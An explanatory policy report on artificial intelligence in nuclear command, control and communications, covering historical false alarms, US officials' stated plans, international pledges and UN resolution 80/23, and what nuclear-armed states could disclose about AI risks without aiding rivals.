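# AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems: Disclosing Risk, Testing Reliability and Engineering for Safe Failure

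## Where AI enters nuclear weapons systems and how it can go wrong

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states has its own NC3 and is modernising its nuclear forces. In the United States, senior officers want artificial intelligence (AI) in the new NC3 and promise that a human will always decide whether to use the weapons. But a leader relies on information from sensors, software and staff to make that decision, and other machines transmit the order afterwards, so AI could still affect both the decision and the transmission of the order.

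US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, has disclosed more about this than its counterparts elsewhere, so most of the detail below is American. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of thirty nuclear and AI specialists, puts the US nuclear command, control and communications system at more than 250 separate programmes, serving an arsenal of over 3,700 weapons. The retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), counts over 100 systems in the Air Force alone and points out that many ordinary military networks feed into the nuclear ones without being part of them.

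### The always/never requirement

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Engineers and officers call this the always/never requirement. Its two halves conflict, because a lock that stops a thief can also stop a legitimate crew, and a procedure that sends an order in two minutes leaves little time to discover that the order is a mistake.

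Early warning, the part of NC3 that detects and assesses a possible incoming attack, involves a form of the same conflict. A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed attack). With a given set of sensors, making the system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Only better information, or better use of it, reduces both, and this is the credible argument for AI in early warning. Anyone making this argument must account for the fact that every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, because no state has ever suffered one.

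The errors are dangerous because there is little time to catch them. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast takes much less. Detection, assessment and the transmission of orders all use up part of that time. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) puts the president's share at tens of minutes at best, and possibly far less. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, the option of firing one's own missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them in their silos. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. In other crises, as Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks. The short deadline is partly a matter of policy, and the policy looks settled. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the Senate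 Armed Services Committee asked Correll, the nominee to head Strategic Command, whether he would lower the alert level of the land-based missiles, and he answered no.

### AI at each step of the chain

"AI" here covers two kinds of software. In rule-based programs, which the military has long used, people write every if/then instruction. In machine learning, engineers give a program many labeled examples, such as satellite images with and without a missile launcher, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting model often outperforms hand-written rules, but even its makers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Most of these models classify or predict. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and images, and the Federation of American Scientists found it unclear from public reporting whether nuclear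 command, control and communications (NC3) systems contain any.

Machine-learning models tend to lack robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen by an adversary. The problem is worse in nuclear weapons systems because there are so few real cases to train on. The Future of Life Institute's literature review, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), concludes that developers would have to simulate most of the training data.

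In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, divided NC3 into Detect, Decide and Direct. The seven steps below fall within these three parts.

The chain begins with sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust shortly after launch, ground radars track the missile later in its flight, and intelligence adds context. A model could pick faint signals out of noise, recognise launchers in images or flag odd readings. Colonel Ryan Rose, a Space Force officer quoted by TWZ, also wants AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, a use that hardly anyone objects to. Correll told the senators that he wants to add "non-traditional" sensors to the warning network to make warnings more accurate. Those sensors would produce more data to sift, and machine learning would presumably do some of that work.

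The next step, warning, turns sensor readings into a report of a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' most concrete claim about present use is that the United States already employs "classic", rule-based AI to fuse data from several command centres for early warning. The claim comes from specialists at an unclassified meeting and is not an official disclosure. Official statements mostly give reasons for wanting AI. In 2024, Cotton cited an overwhelming flow of sensor data and growing worries about cybersecurity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

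Assessment means determining whether the warning is real, who is attacking, how large the attack is and what its targets are. In the United States, two commands share this work. Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data, while Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the whole operation. An AI model could weigh conflicting reports and assign a probability to each explanation. Analysts discuss this possibility, but the official statements described here do not go that far.

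The officials are much more forthcoming about using AI to advise the leader. Cotton testified that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). According to TWZ, he had said in November 2024 that if the president asked how to carry out an instruction, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He wanted AI for intelligence products and for keeping track of his own forces, and he ruled out anything like the computer in the film *WarGames* that runs a nuclear war by itself. Software that summarises information or proposes options to decision-makers is called decision support.

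The workshop participants put decision support, planning and targeting among the riskier uses, because good data are scarce there and people have less chance to check the output. They also doubted that faster analysis would give the president more time to think, which is one of the main arguments for using AI. It may instead encourage everybody to decide faster, and a government can gain decision time in other ways, such as changing its doctrine. None of these uses appears imminent from the public evidence. Cotton said at an event covered by Breaking Defense that Strategic Command must first centralise its data. Much of the existing equipment is also too old to run modern AI.

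In the United States, only the president can authorise a nuclear launch. When officials discuss this stage, they speak of a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. (A human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in.) Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) explains that the phrase has in practice meant people who check what the NC3 systems report, deal with technical faults and take the launch decision. Cotton makes a broad promise that a person will stay involved in every step that matters for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers the advice as well as the choice. The human's role is less clear, even among officers on the same panel. At the 2025 symposium that TWZ attended, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara described a president who decides, while Major General Ty Neuman described the much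 more limited role of making sure that the transmitted data are right.

Neuman also gave the clearest account of AI in transmission. An order from the president to a submarine or a bomber could take many routes, some of which an enemy may have compromised. He wants AI to pick the fastest and most secure route because, he argues, a human operator will not be able to tell which one that is. But then the operator cannot check the AI's choice either, so human approval of the route would be a formality. The stakes are still lower than in warning, provided that a separate mechanism authenticates the order, because a bad choice of route can delay or lose a genuine order, violating the "always" requirement, but cannot create a false one. This may be why an earlier Nuclear Threat Initiative study, summarised by the Future of Life Institute, rated communications as the area where AI was most likely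 to be stabilising, and most other uses as uncertain or worse. AI could also help to detect intruders in the networks, and Cotton's testimony includes it in his plans for NC3 cybersecurity.

At the last step, execution, crews confirm that an order is authentic and launch. Congress has made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" at this step. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some analysts want to delegate even nuclear decisions to automated systems, and cites a 2024 article calling for an American "dead hand". The name comes from a Soviet system, also known as Perimeter, which by most accounts would have let a small crew in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Such a design is called fail-deadly because loss of contact leads towards retaliation,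 whereas a fault in a fail-safe design leaves the system in a state known to be harmless.

Published accounts disagree about how much AI is already in place. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The workshop participants had assumed in February 2025 that AI was already in NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The Arms Control Association had gone further in November 2024, saying that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI-powered analysis and decision support in their nuclear systems as well as their conventional ones.

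This disagreement is partly about definitions, because the workshop's one specific example is a rule-based program that many people would no longer call AI. Shanahan's sentence is still hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, part of which Shanahan quotes. Cotton spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which is clearly an intention. Most likely, US early warning now uses older automation, Strategic Command intends to add machine learning, and outsiders cannot tell how far that work has progressed. There is even less public evidence about China and Russia.

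### Three false alarms

Computerized warning systems failed long before they used machine learning. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Simulated attack data meant for training and tests had entered the live system, which sent it to other command posts as real. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers bypassed the computer and checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

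The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip in a communications device at NORAD. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more, then none, then new ones. Bomber crews started their engines. To show that the line was working, the device continually sent messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the failing chip began replacing some zeros with twos. Officers saw that different command posts were getting different numbers, that the numbers made no sense as an attack, and that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault came back three days later.

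In the Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, the sensor itself was wrong. A recently introduced satellite system reported one launch from the United States and then four more, because it had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, detected none.

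In the two American cases, people had just enough time to check a second source of evidence that the fault had not affected. Petrov had to decide before his second source could help, so he relied on his idea of what an attack would look like. That is a much weaker protection, because an officer with different expectations might have passed the warning up the chain of command.

All three alarms started in early-warning systems, so it is odd that the 2025 workshop listed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI. Participants may have been thinking of simple data fusion that follows rules people can inspect. The Arms Control Association calls it premature to rely on machine-learning algorithms for pattern analysis in early warning, and the three alarms seem to support its caution. A model that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate could hide the kind of disagreement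 between sources that exposed the faults in 1979 and 1980. If it were designed to look for such disagreement, however, it might have caught the 1980 fault sooner than the officers did.

### An error that passes through human hands

The Arms Control Association describes a new kind of failure, against which a human decision may offer little protection. Developers want a model that recognises the start of a nuclear attack, but they have no real attacks to train it on, so they simulate thousands of surprise attacks. The model becomes overfitted, meaning it learns patterns from its training examples that don't hold generally. If, as a hypothetical example, most of the simulated attacks opened with missiles hitting radar stations, the model might learn that nuclear attacks generally start that way.

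Years later, in a conventional war, the enemy fires ordinary missiles at a radar station. The model reports that a nuclear attack has probably begun. An officer checks the satellites, as officers did in 1979. This time the satellites confirm the warning, because the missiles are real and only the interpretation is wrong. Planning software starts from the model's assessment and lists the options for a nuclear response first. The president consults advisers who all rely on the same assessment, and decides within a few minutes. A person approves every step, so the process meets even Cotton's broad version of the human in the loop. People's tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking would make the error harder to stop, but even a careful president can choose wrongly when given false information.

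A faulty model can cause harm even if it is outside NC3. Shanahan worries more about adjacent systems, such as image recognition for ordinary surveillance or a language model used to draft an intelligence summary. Their mistakes can enter nuclear assessments with no indication of their source, and leaders may never learn that AI shaped what they read. He wants US officials to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to the assessments behind nuclear options. An adversary might also cause errors deliberately by tampering with a model's training data (data poisoning).

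Human analysts also misread events, and Shanahan concedes that some of these effects might not differ much from those before AI. But a commander can ask an analyst for reasons, and a second analyst may disagree. If several offices use copies of one model, the copies will tend to make the same mistake at the same time, and their matching outputs can look like independent confirmation.

The workshop participants knew of no process or measure in the US government for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. Judging one requires answers to three questions. What do states disclose about the risks, and what more could they disclose without weakening themselves? How much can testing show about a failure that must almost never happen? Can engineers build the system to fail safely?

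## What nuclear-armed states have disclosed so far

The public record on AI in nuclear weapons systems consists largely of promises. To judge the danger, an outsider would want to know who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, where software influences that decision, how engineers test the software, and what has already gone wrong. Governments readily say who decides but disclose little about the rest, and most of what they do disclose comes from the United States.

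### The promise and its wordings

The current commitment to human control of nuclear weapons dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised, in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions to use nuclear weapons. (The NPT recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.) The Pentagon made much the same commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

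General Cotton later repeated this promise to the Senate. The word "informing" makes it broad. The word "critical" narrows it, but it is unclear how much, because the working paper doesn't list the actions that the three governments consider critical. A program that discards most of the sensor readings before any analyst sees them might or might not qualify. "Involvement" is loose too, since an officer who merely watches a screen is involved.

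Britain had made its own commitment about a month earlier, in the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. The Ministry of Defence promised to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. The promise allows for AI in those systems but does not confirm that they contain any.

The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt the promise. In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, it proposed a Political Declaration on military AI, whose draft asked all states to accept the nuclear wording. The final version has no nuclear clause. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dates it to 9 November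 2023. The clause may have been dropped because most of the governments that the United States hoped would sign have no nuclear weapons.

The declaration's remaining text contains the most direct language on testing that any nuclear-armed state has endorsed. It says that military AI should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing for well-defined uses and throughout its service life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its operators should monitor it to check that its safety features have not degraded. Operators should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States, Britain and France endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China did not. The text does not exempt nuclear systems, so the testing clause presumably covers them. However, the declaration is not legally binding, does not define what counts as passing a test, and does not require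 anyone to publish results.

China made its first comparable statement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which other governments later quoted to them in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It mattered politically that China had said anything, but the wording is much narrower than that of 2022 because it omits both "informing" and "executing". A government could let a model assess the attack, rank the options and route the order, and still keep the Lima promise as long as a person decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

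In the United States, the promise also has some basis in statute. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it and instead included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. This statement is the source of the "positive human actions" requirement described earlier. It also covers more than the launch itself, since AI should not compromise the functioning of the weapons or the validation of messages from commanders. However, the statement is worded as what "should" happen, and a statement of policy is weaker than a ban on spending.

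### Who decides in the other six states

The remaining nuclear-armed states have mostly published rules about who is in charge of their nuclear weapons. Few of these rules concern software, so the states presumably wrote them with disobedient officers and surprise attacks in mind.

Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. One condition under which Russia might use them is receiving reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. A launch could therefore depend on the warning system's output. The doctrine does not explain how Russia would establish that the information was reliable, which outsiders would need to know to assess AI in early warning. Russia's best-known disclosure about automation concerns Perimeter, the "dead hand" system. Sergei Karakayev, the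 commander of the missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty.

North Korea has published something closer to the opposite of the promise. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces and then provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could refer to a machine, or to officers carrying out orders that Kim gave in advance. The second reading seems likelier, because the law refers to an operational plan fixed beforehand. Either way the policy is fail-deadly, and Pyongyang had an obvious reason to publish it: the threat deters nobody who has not heard of it. (Britain plans for the same contingency with sealed letters, in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.)

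China places its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. India's government announced in 2003 that only civilian political leaders, acting through a Nuclear Command Authority, could authorise retaliation. Pakistan has a similar body under its prime minister. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no declared policy on who would order their use or on the role of AI.

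### Resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these scattered statements into a general expectation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had already used a June report on military AI to urge every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bruun and colleagues recount. Mexico began consultations on a draft resolution in July and presented it on 30 October to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record, Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft created no new process or mechanism and had no budgetary implications. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding.

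In the first operative paragraph, the UN General Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI. This is broader than the pledges described above because it covers the systems themselves, not only the actions that a government considers critical. In the second, it urges the nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies under which such systems remain subject to human control and cannot autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. The policies should also put this principle into practice. The states should voluntarily inform "relevant forums" about their measures and how they implement them, "without prejudice to national security".

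The request to inform other states is the part most relevant to disclosure. A government that complied would have to describe a mechanism, whereas until now it has only had to affirm a principle. However, compliance is voluntary, secondary to national security, and not verified.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, and had the same opponents except for the Central African Republic (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

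The three other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the resolution. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, all nuclear-weapon states either opposed it or abstained. That means China abstained, and so did India and Pakistan if "nuclear-weapon states" includes those outside the NPT.

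It is odd that three of the votes against came from the governments that had made the broad promise in the first place. They explained themselves jointly, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October. The resolution, they argued, did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI applications. They then restated the 2022 promise in full. (This is informative about the United States, because it shows the Trump administration keeping the broad wording that it had inherited from Biden.)

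The complaint about balance has some merit. The resolution mentions benefits mainly for verifying disarmament and does not address the argument that AI could make warnings more accurate. Australia wanted more on the opportunities but voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, although its delegate said in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, a US ally protected by American nuclear weapons, abstained because of the balance between risks and opportunities. Since Japan only abstained over this defect, it seems a weak reason for three states to vote against a text so close to their own policy.

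The United States may have voted against the resolution because it generally opposes the UN discussing military AI. It also opposed a wider resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly adopted the same day. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's worry about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France, however, co-sponsored the wider resolution, so their objection must be to something in the nuclear text. The most likely candidates are the demand for control over whole systems, which goes beyond their pledge, and the invitation to report on implementation. This is a guess, because the joint statement mentions neither.

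Russia gave fuller reasons. Its delegate told the committee that separating the nuclear aspects of AI from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that the states with nuclear weapons should be the main parties to any discussion of such sensitive matters. He also called the initiative premature, arguing that there was no shared understanding of what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment could be interpreted in different ways.

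The last point is correct, though it also suits a government that does not want to make a commitment. Outsiders disagree about whether the software now in American early warning counts as AI, and the difference between the 2022 and Lima wordings shows how much the meaning of "human control" can vary. Switzerland voted yes but made a related criticism. Its delegate said the text did not account for what is specific to ensuring human control in the nuclear field. But if definitions are the obstacle, a state can remove it on its own side by publishing the definition it uses, which Russia did not do.

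China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all explained their votes on other nuclear drafts on 30 October, but none of them mentioned this one, although India referred delegates to a longer written statement. China did address disclosure in general when it announced that it would vote against a Japanese resolution. It objected to attempts to turn nuclear transparency measures into uniform standards. Its delegate argued that differences in transparency should be accepted and that each country should decide voluntarily what to reveal according to its own conditions. That position is older than the debate over AI and has an obvious basis in China's circumstances, because a state with a smaller arsenal has more to fear from an enemy who knows where its weapons are.

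Egypt voted yes but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original draft's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support the resulting text.

### The record in 2026

Governments had several chances to add to the record in 2026 but used few of them. The third REAIM summit, which the organisers had postponed from the previous September, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its closing document, a set of voluntary principles on human responsibility, risk assessment and testing. Britain and France endorsed it, but the United States and China, which had jointly affirmed human control in Lima, did not.

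The NPT review conference that followed ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) adds that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. A review conference can still be useful when it ends without agreement. The 2022 conference also produced no agreed document, but it was the occasion for the American, British and French working paper.

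In June, diplomats met in Geneva for the informal exchanges on military AI that the wider resolution had set up. They mostly discussed conventional warfare. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that numerous participants insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions. Such statements in a general meeting give other states no new information about anyone's systems.

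India made the only clear addition by a nuclear-armed state. On 19 October Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India in the First Committee, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He added that India holds to the principle that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) covers only that decision, as the Lima statement did, although the headline suggests something more ambitious. Nuclear-armed states rarely admit that there is a problem, as Tewari did, but he does not specify the questions in the quoted passages.

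Counting India, five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly addressed AI in connection with human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and three of those five have made commitments that go further.

Resolution 80/23 placed AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on the provisional agenda for the UN General Assembly's autumn 2026 session, which gave states an opportunity to propose a second resolution on the subject. It is unclear from press coverage of the session whether anyone brought one to a vote.

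The year's last appeal came from the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. There, 75 member states called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned of the dangers of adding AI and other new technologies to command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

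### Use, testing and failure

These declarations contain no inventory or examples of where AI is used. The public has learned what it knows from American officers who need something from Congress or industry. Cotton described his plans for machine learning in testimony to a committee that helps set his budget, and Correll wrote about non-traditional sensors because senators had to confirm him. Officers also speak at industry events, where they hope companies will build what they want. Russia and China have no legislature that can withhold money or a job until it gets an answer, so their silence is poor evidence about how much AI they use.

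Even the American disclosures mostly describe intentions. They identify the tasks Strategic Command would like to give to software, but not the models it has installed, the data it trained them on, or the proposals it rejected. The rejected proposals would be especially informative about risk because they would show which uses officials consider too dangerous.

The record on testing consists of the clause in the Political Declaration and whatever follows from the Pentagon's general rules for military software. None of the declarations, votes and laws described here contains a test result for an AI component in NC3 or a failure rate that a government would accept. Officials also have not explained in these texts how they would test a model for an event that has never happened.

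The preamble to resolution 80/23 contains the most specific list of risks in any of these official texts. It covers shorter times for action and response, distorted information reaching decision-makers, malfunction and intrusion, biases in training data, and "hallucinations", the false but plausible outputs of generative models. Mexico, which led the drafting, has no nuclear weapons, and its diplomats had no inside knowledge of any NC3 system, so the list describes AI in general. Switzerland also complained that the passage confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Governments with experience of these systems could have corrected the list, but they voted against the resolution or abstained.

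Nuclear-armed states generally disclose their policy on who decides to use nuclear weapons, but almost nothing about the risks of AI. They do sometimes disclose failures. In October 1980, four months after the faulty chip at NORAD, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report on the false alarms, and Congress's audit office published a study of the warning computers in 1981. The Soviet Union was far more secretive, and its false alarm of September 1983 became public only in the 1990s, after the country had dissolved.

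The American inquiries were possible because the failures were conspicuous. A machine-learning model that misjudged an enemy's intentions, or left a relevant report out of a summary, might produce output that looked normal. If no crisis followed, nobody would have a reason to investigate, and the government might never find the failure and so have nothing to disclose.

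## What more a state could disclose, and what secrecy protects

Governments that decline to describe the AI in their nuclear systems usually cite national security, sometimes with good reason. Suppose a model that analyses satellite data tends to err when sunlight strikes high clouds at a certain angle, as the Soviet system did in 1983. Publishing those conditions would help the country's citizens and allies understand the danger of a false alarm. But it would also show an enemy how to fake a launch (spoofing) and when to carry out a real one, because officers who expect false alarms under those conditions may dismiss a true warning.

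If the same government stated that no AI component ever handles a launch order, an enemy could do very little with that, because it still would not know how the order travels or how crews authenticate it. Officials can cite national security to withhold either statement, but only the one about the sensor would help an attacker.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races cost both sides so much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state can remove this fear by allowing inspections, but that an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

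In their model, one state could secretly build a new weapon and a rival wants to prevent it. In each period the arming state can pay a cost k for a probability λ of success, and the rival detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. (A successful one reveals itself.) If the rival finds out, the deal ends and both sides face the war or arms race they would have had without it. Avoiding that outcome saves a surplus S, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the weapon, V is what it gets if the deal ends, and δ discounts the future. The state will comply if

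δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is the reward, weighted by the chance that cheating is detected, and the right side is what the state expects to gain by cheating. As a made-up example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 over time, with δ = 0.99, k = 1, λ = 0.1, W = 70 and V = 30, and conflict destroys 10, so that S = 10. The rival must then detect at least about 22 per cent of attempts to cheat in each period. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

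If the rival's own satellites and spies can provide the detection a deal needs, the arming state doesn't have to disclose anything. Otherwise the arming state must cooperate, and the deal must also meet a security requirement: what the rival learns must not improve its prospects in a conflict so much that it prefers conflict to the deal. In the example, conflict is initially worth 60 to the rival, and the deal fails if openness raises that value above about 67. If detection requires access that would push the value past this limit, no deal is possible.

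The severity of the trade-off depends partly on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing the rival wants to check. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have shown France that British stocks of war material were dangerously low and that Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth little. The superpowers did better with the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, and the final treaty relied on narrower inspections. American negotiators had also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

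AI in NC3 looks like a hard case for verification. Software is easy to copy, alter and hide, so a rival would need deep access to be sure of anything, and this software runs alongside some of a state's most closely guarded secrets, such as its war plans and the limits of its sensors. Written disclosure is much less intrusive than inspection, but Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness too, and warn that readers may infer more from them than the government meant to reveal.

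Their model concerns deals, but the same reasoning applies to disclosures a state makes on its own. A rival that fears that an American AI model could start a war by mistake has a reason to keep its own missiles on higher alert, which endangers Americans. The United States gains from disclosure when it reduces that danger by more than it improves the rival's chances in an actual attack. A government that wants to be feared, as North Korea does when it advertises automatic retaliation, gains less.

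### Six disclosures, from the least revealing to the most

A state could disclose at least six kinds of information about AI in its nuclear systems. The table orders them roughly by how much they reveal.

| What the state discloses | Who should receive it | What it would reassure them about | What a rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from which it excludes AI | Everyone, including rivals | AI cannot issue or authenticate a launch order | Very little, though gaps in the list hint at where AI is in use |
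| Functions in which it uses AI | Rivals in general terms, allies in more detail | The rest of the system works as before | Which components to deceive or hack |
| How it tests and reviews AI | Everyone for the procedure, legislators and allies for the findings | Someone other than the developer looks for faults | Conditions that the testers left out |
| Incidents | The rival at once if it could mistake the event for an attack, the public later | The event was an error, and engineers are correcting it | What kind of input confuses the system |
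| Summary risk estimates | Legislators and close allies | The risk is small, or at least falling | How likely the system is to miss an attack |
| Test results and known failure modes | Overseers with security clearance | The safety claims rest on evidence | Instructions for spoofing or evading a sensor |

A state could go further than the existing promises of human control by listing the specific tasks from which it excludes AI. For example, it might state that no machine-learning component writes, authenticates or transmits a launch order. The United States could not safely promise all of that today, since Major General Neuman wants AI to choose the route by which orders travel. The main drawback of such a list is that it would limit the state's freedom of action, which may explain why states have withheld it even though it would help an enemy very little.

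In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose a related commitment, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems such as nuclear-armed drones. They consider this achievable soon because no state is thought to operate such a system yet, although Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. They say the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise relabel its nuclear drones as conventional. This broader ban would be much harder to accept, because armed forces want uncrewed aircraft and submarines for conventional warfare.

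For the functions where a state does use AI, Su and colleagues recommend national declarations. Each nuclear-armed state would outline its strategy for integrating AI and commit itself to safe and responsible use, and the UN Security Council might endorse the result. Russia has already disclosed a fragment of this kind. General Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, told a military newspaper in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According to Su and colleagues, he explained that the AI now being introduced to automate even some routine operations in his forces had not yet been fully studied. An outsider thereby learned that the missile forces were introducing AI for routine work and that their commander had doubts about it. (The word "currently" is less reassuring.)

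A declaration at this level would reveal little, because any competent adversary already assumes that the United States wants AI in early warning. Disclosing more detail would carry more risk. If the declaration named a model's supplier or training data, an attacker could train a similar model and practise deceiving it.

The most detailed proposal on testing is *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, published in 2024 by the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based group of present and former European leaders. It covers quantum computing, deepfakes and anti-satellite weapons as well as AI, and lists fourteen risks, from malfunction and overreliance to the erosion of trust between states. For each risk, it recommends one or more guardrails (assessments, training, good practices or public pledges) and adds open-ended questions for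 a government to ask itself.

Under malfunction, for example, one guardrail is to use new technologies in NC3 only in applications where the state has tested them thoroughly. The matching questions are how the state validates their accuracy and what metrics and benchmarks it uses. Another guardrail is a public pledge to keep such systems out of NC3 unless they are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". The ELN also wants regular checks for automation bias, measurable indicators of operators' over-reliance on a system, and a way for people to override autonomous systems that behave unexpectedly.

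Most of the answers would stay inside the government, but some questions concern disclosure directly. One is how transparently the state has explained its autonomous systems' fail-safe measures to allies and adversaries. The framework's weakness is that it doesn't define an adequate answer. Many questions begin with "how comprehensively" or "how effectively", and an official could answer nearly all of them favourably without lying.

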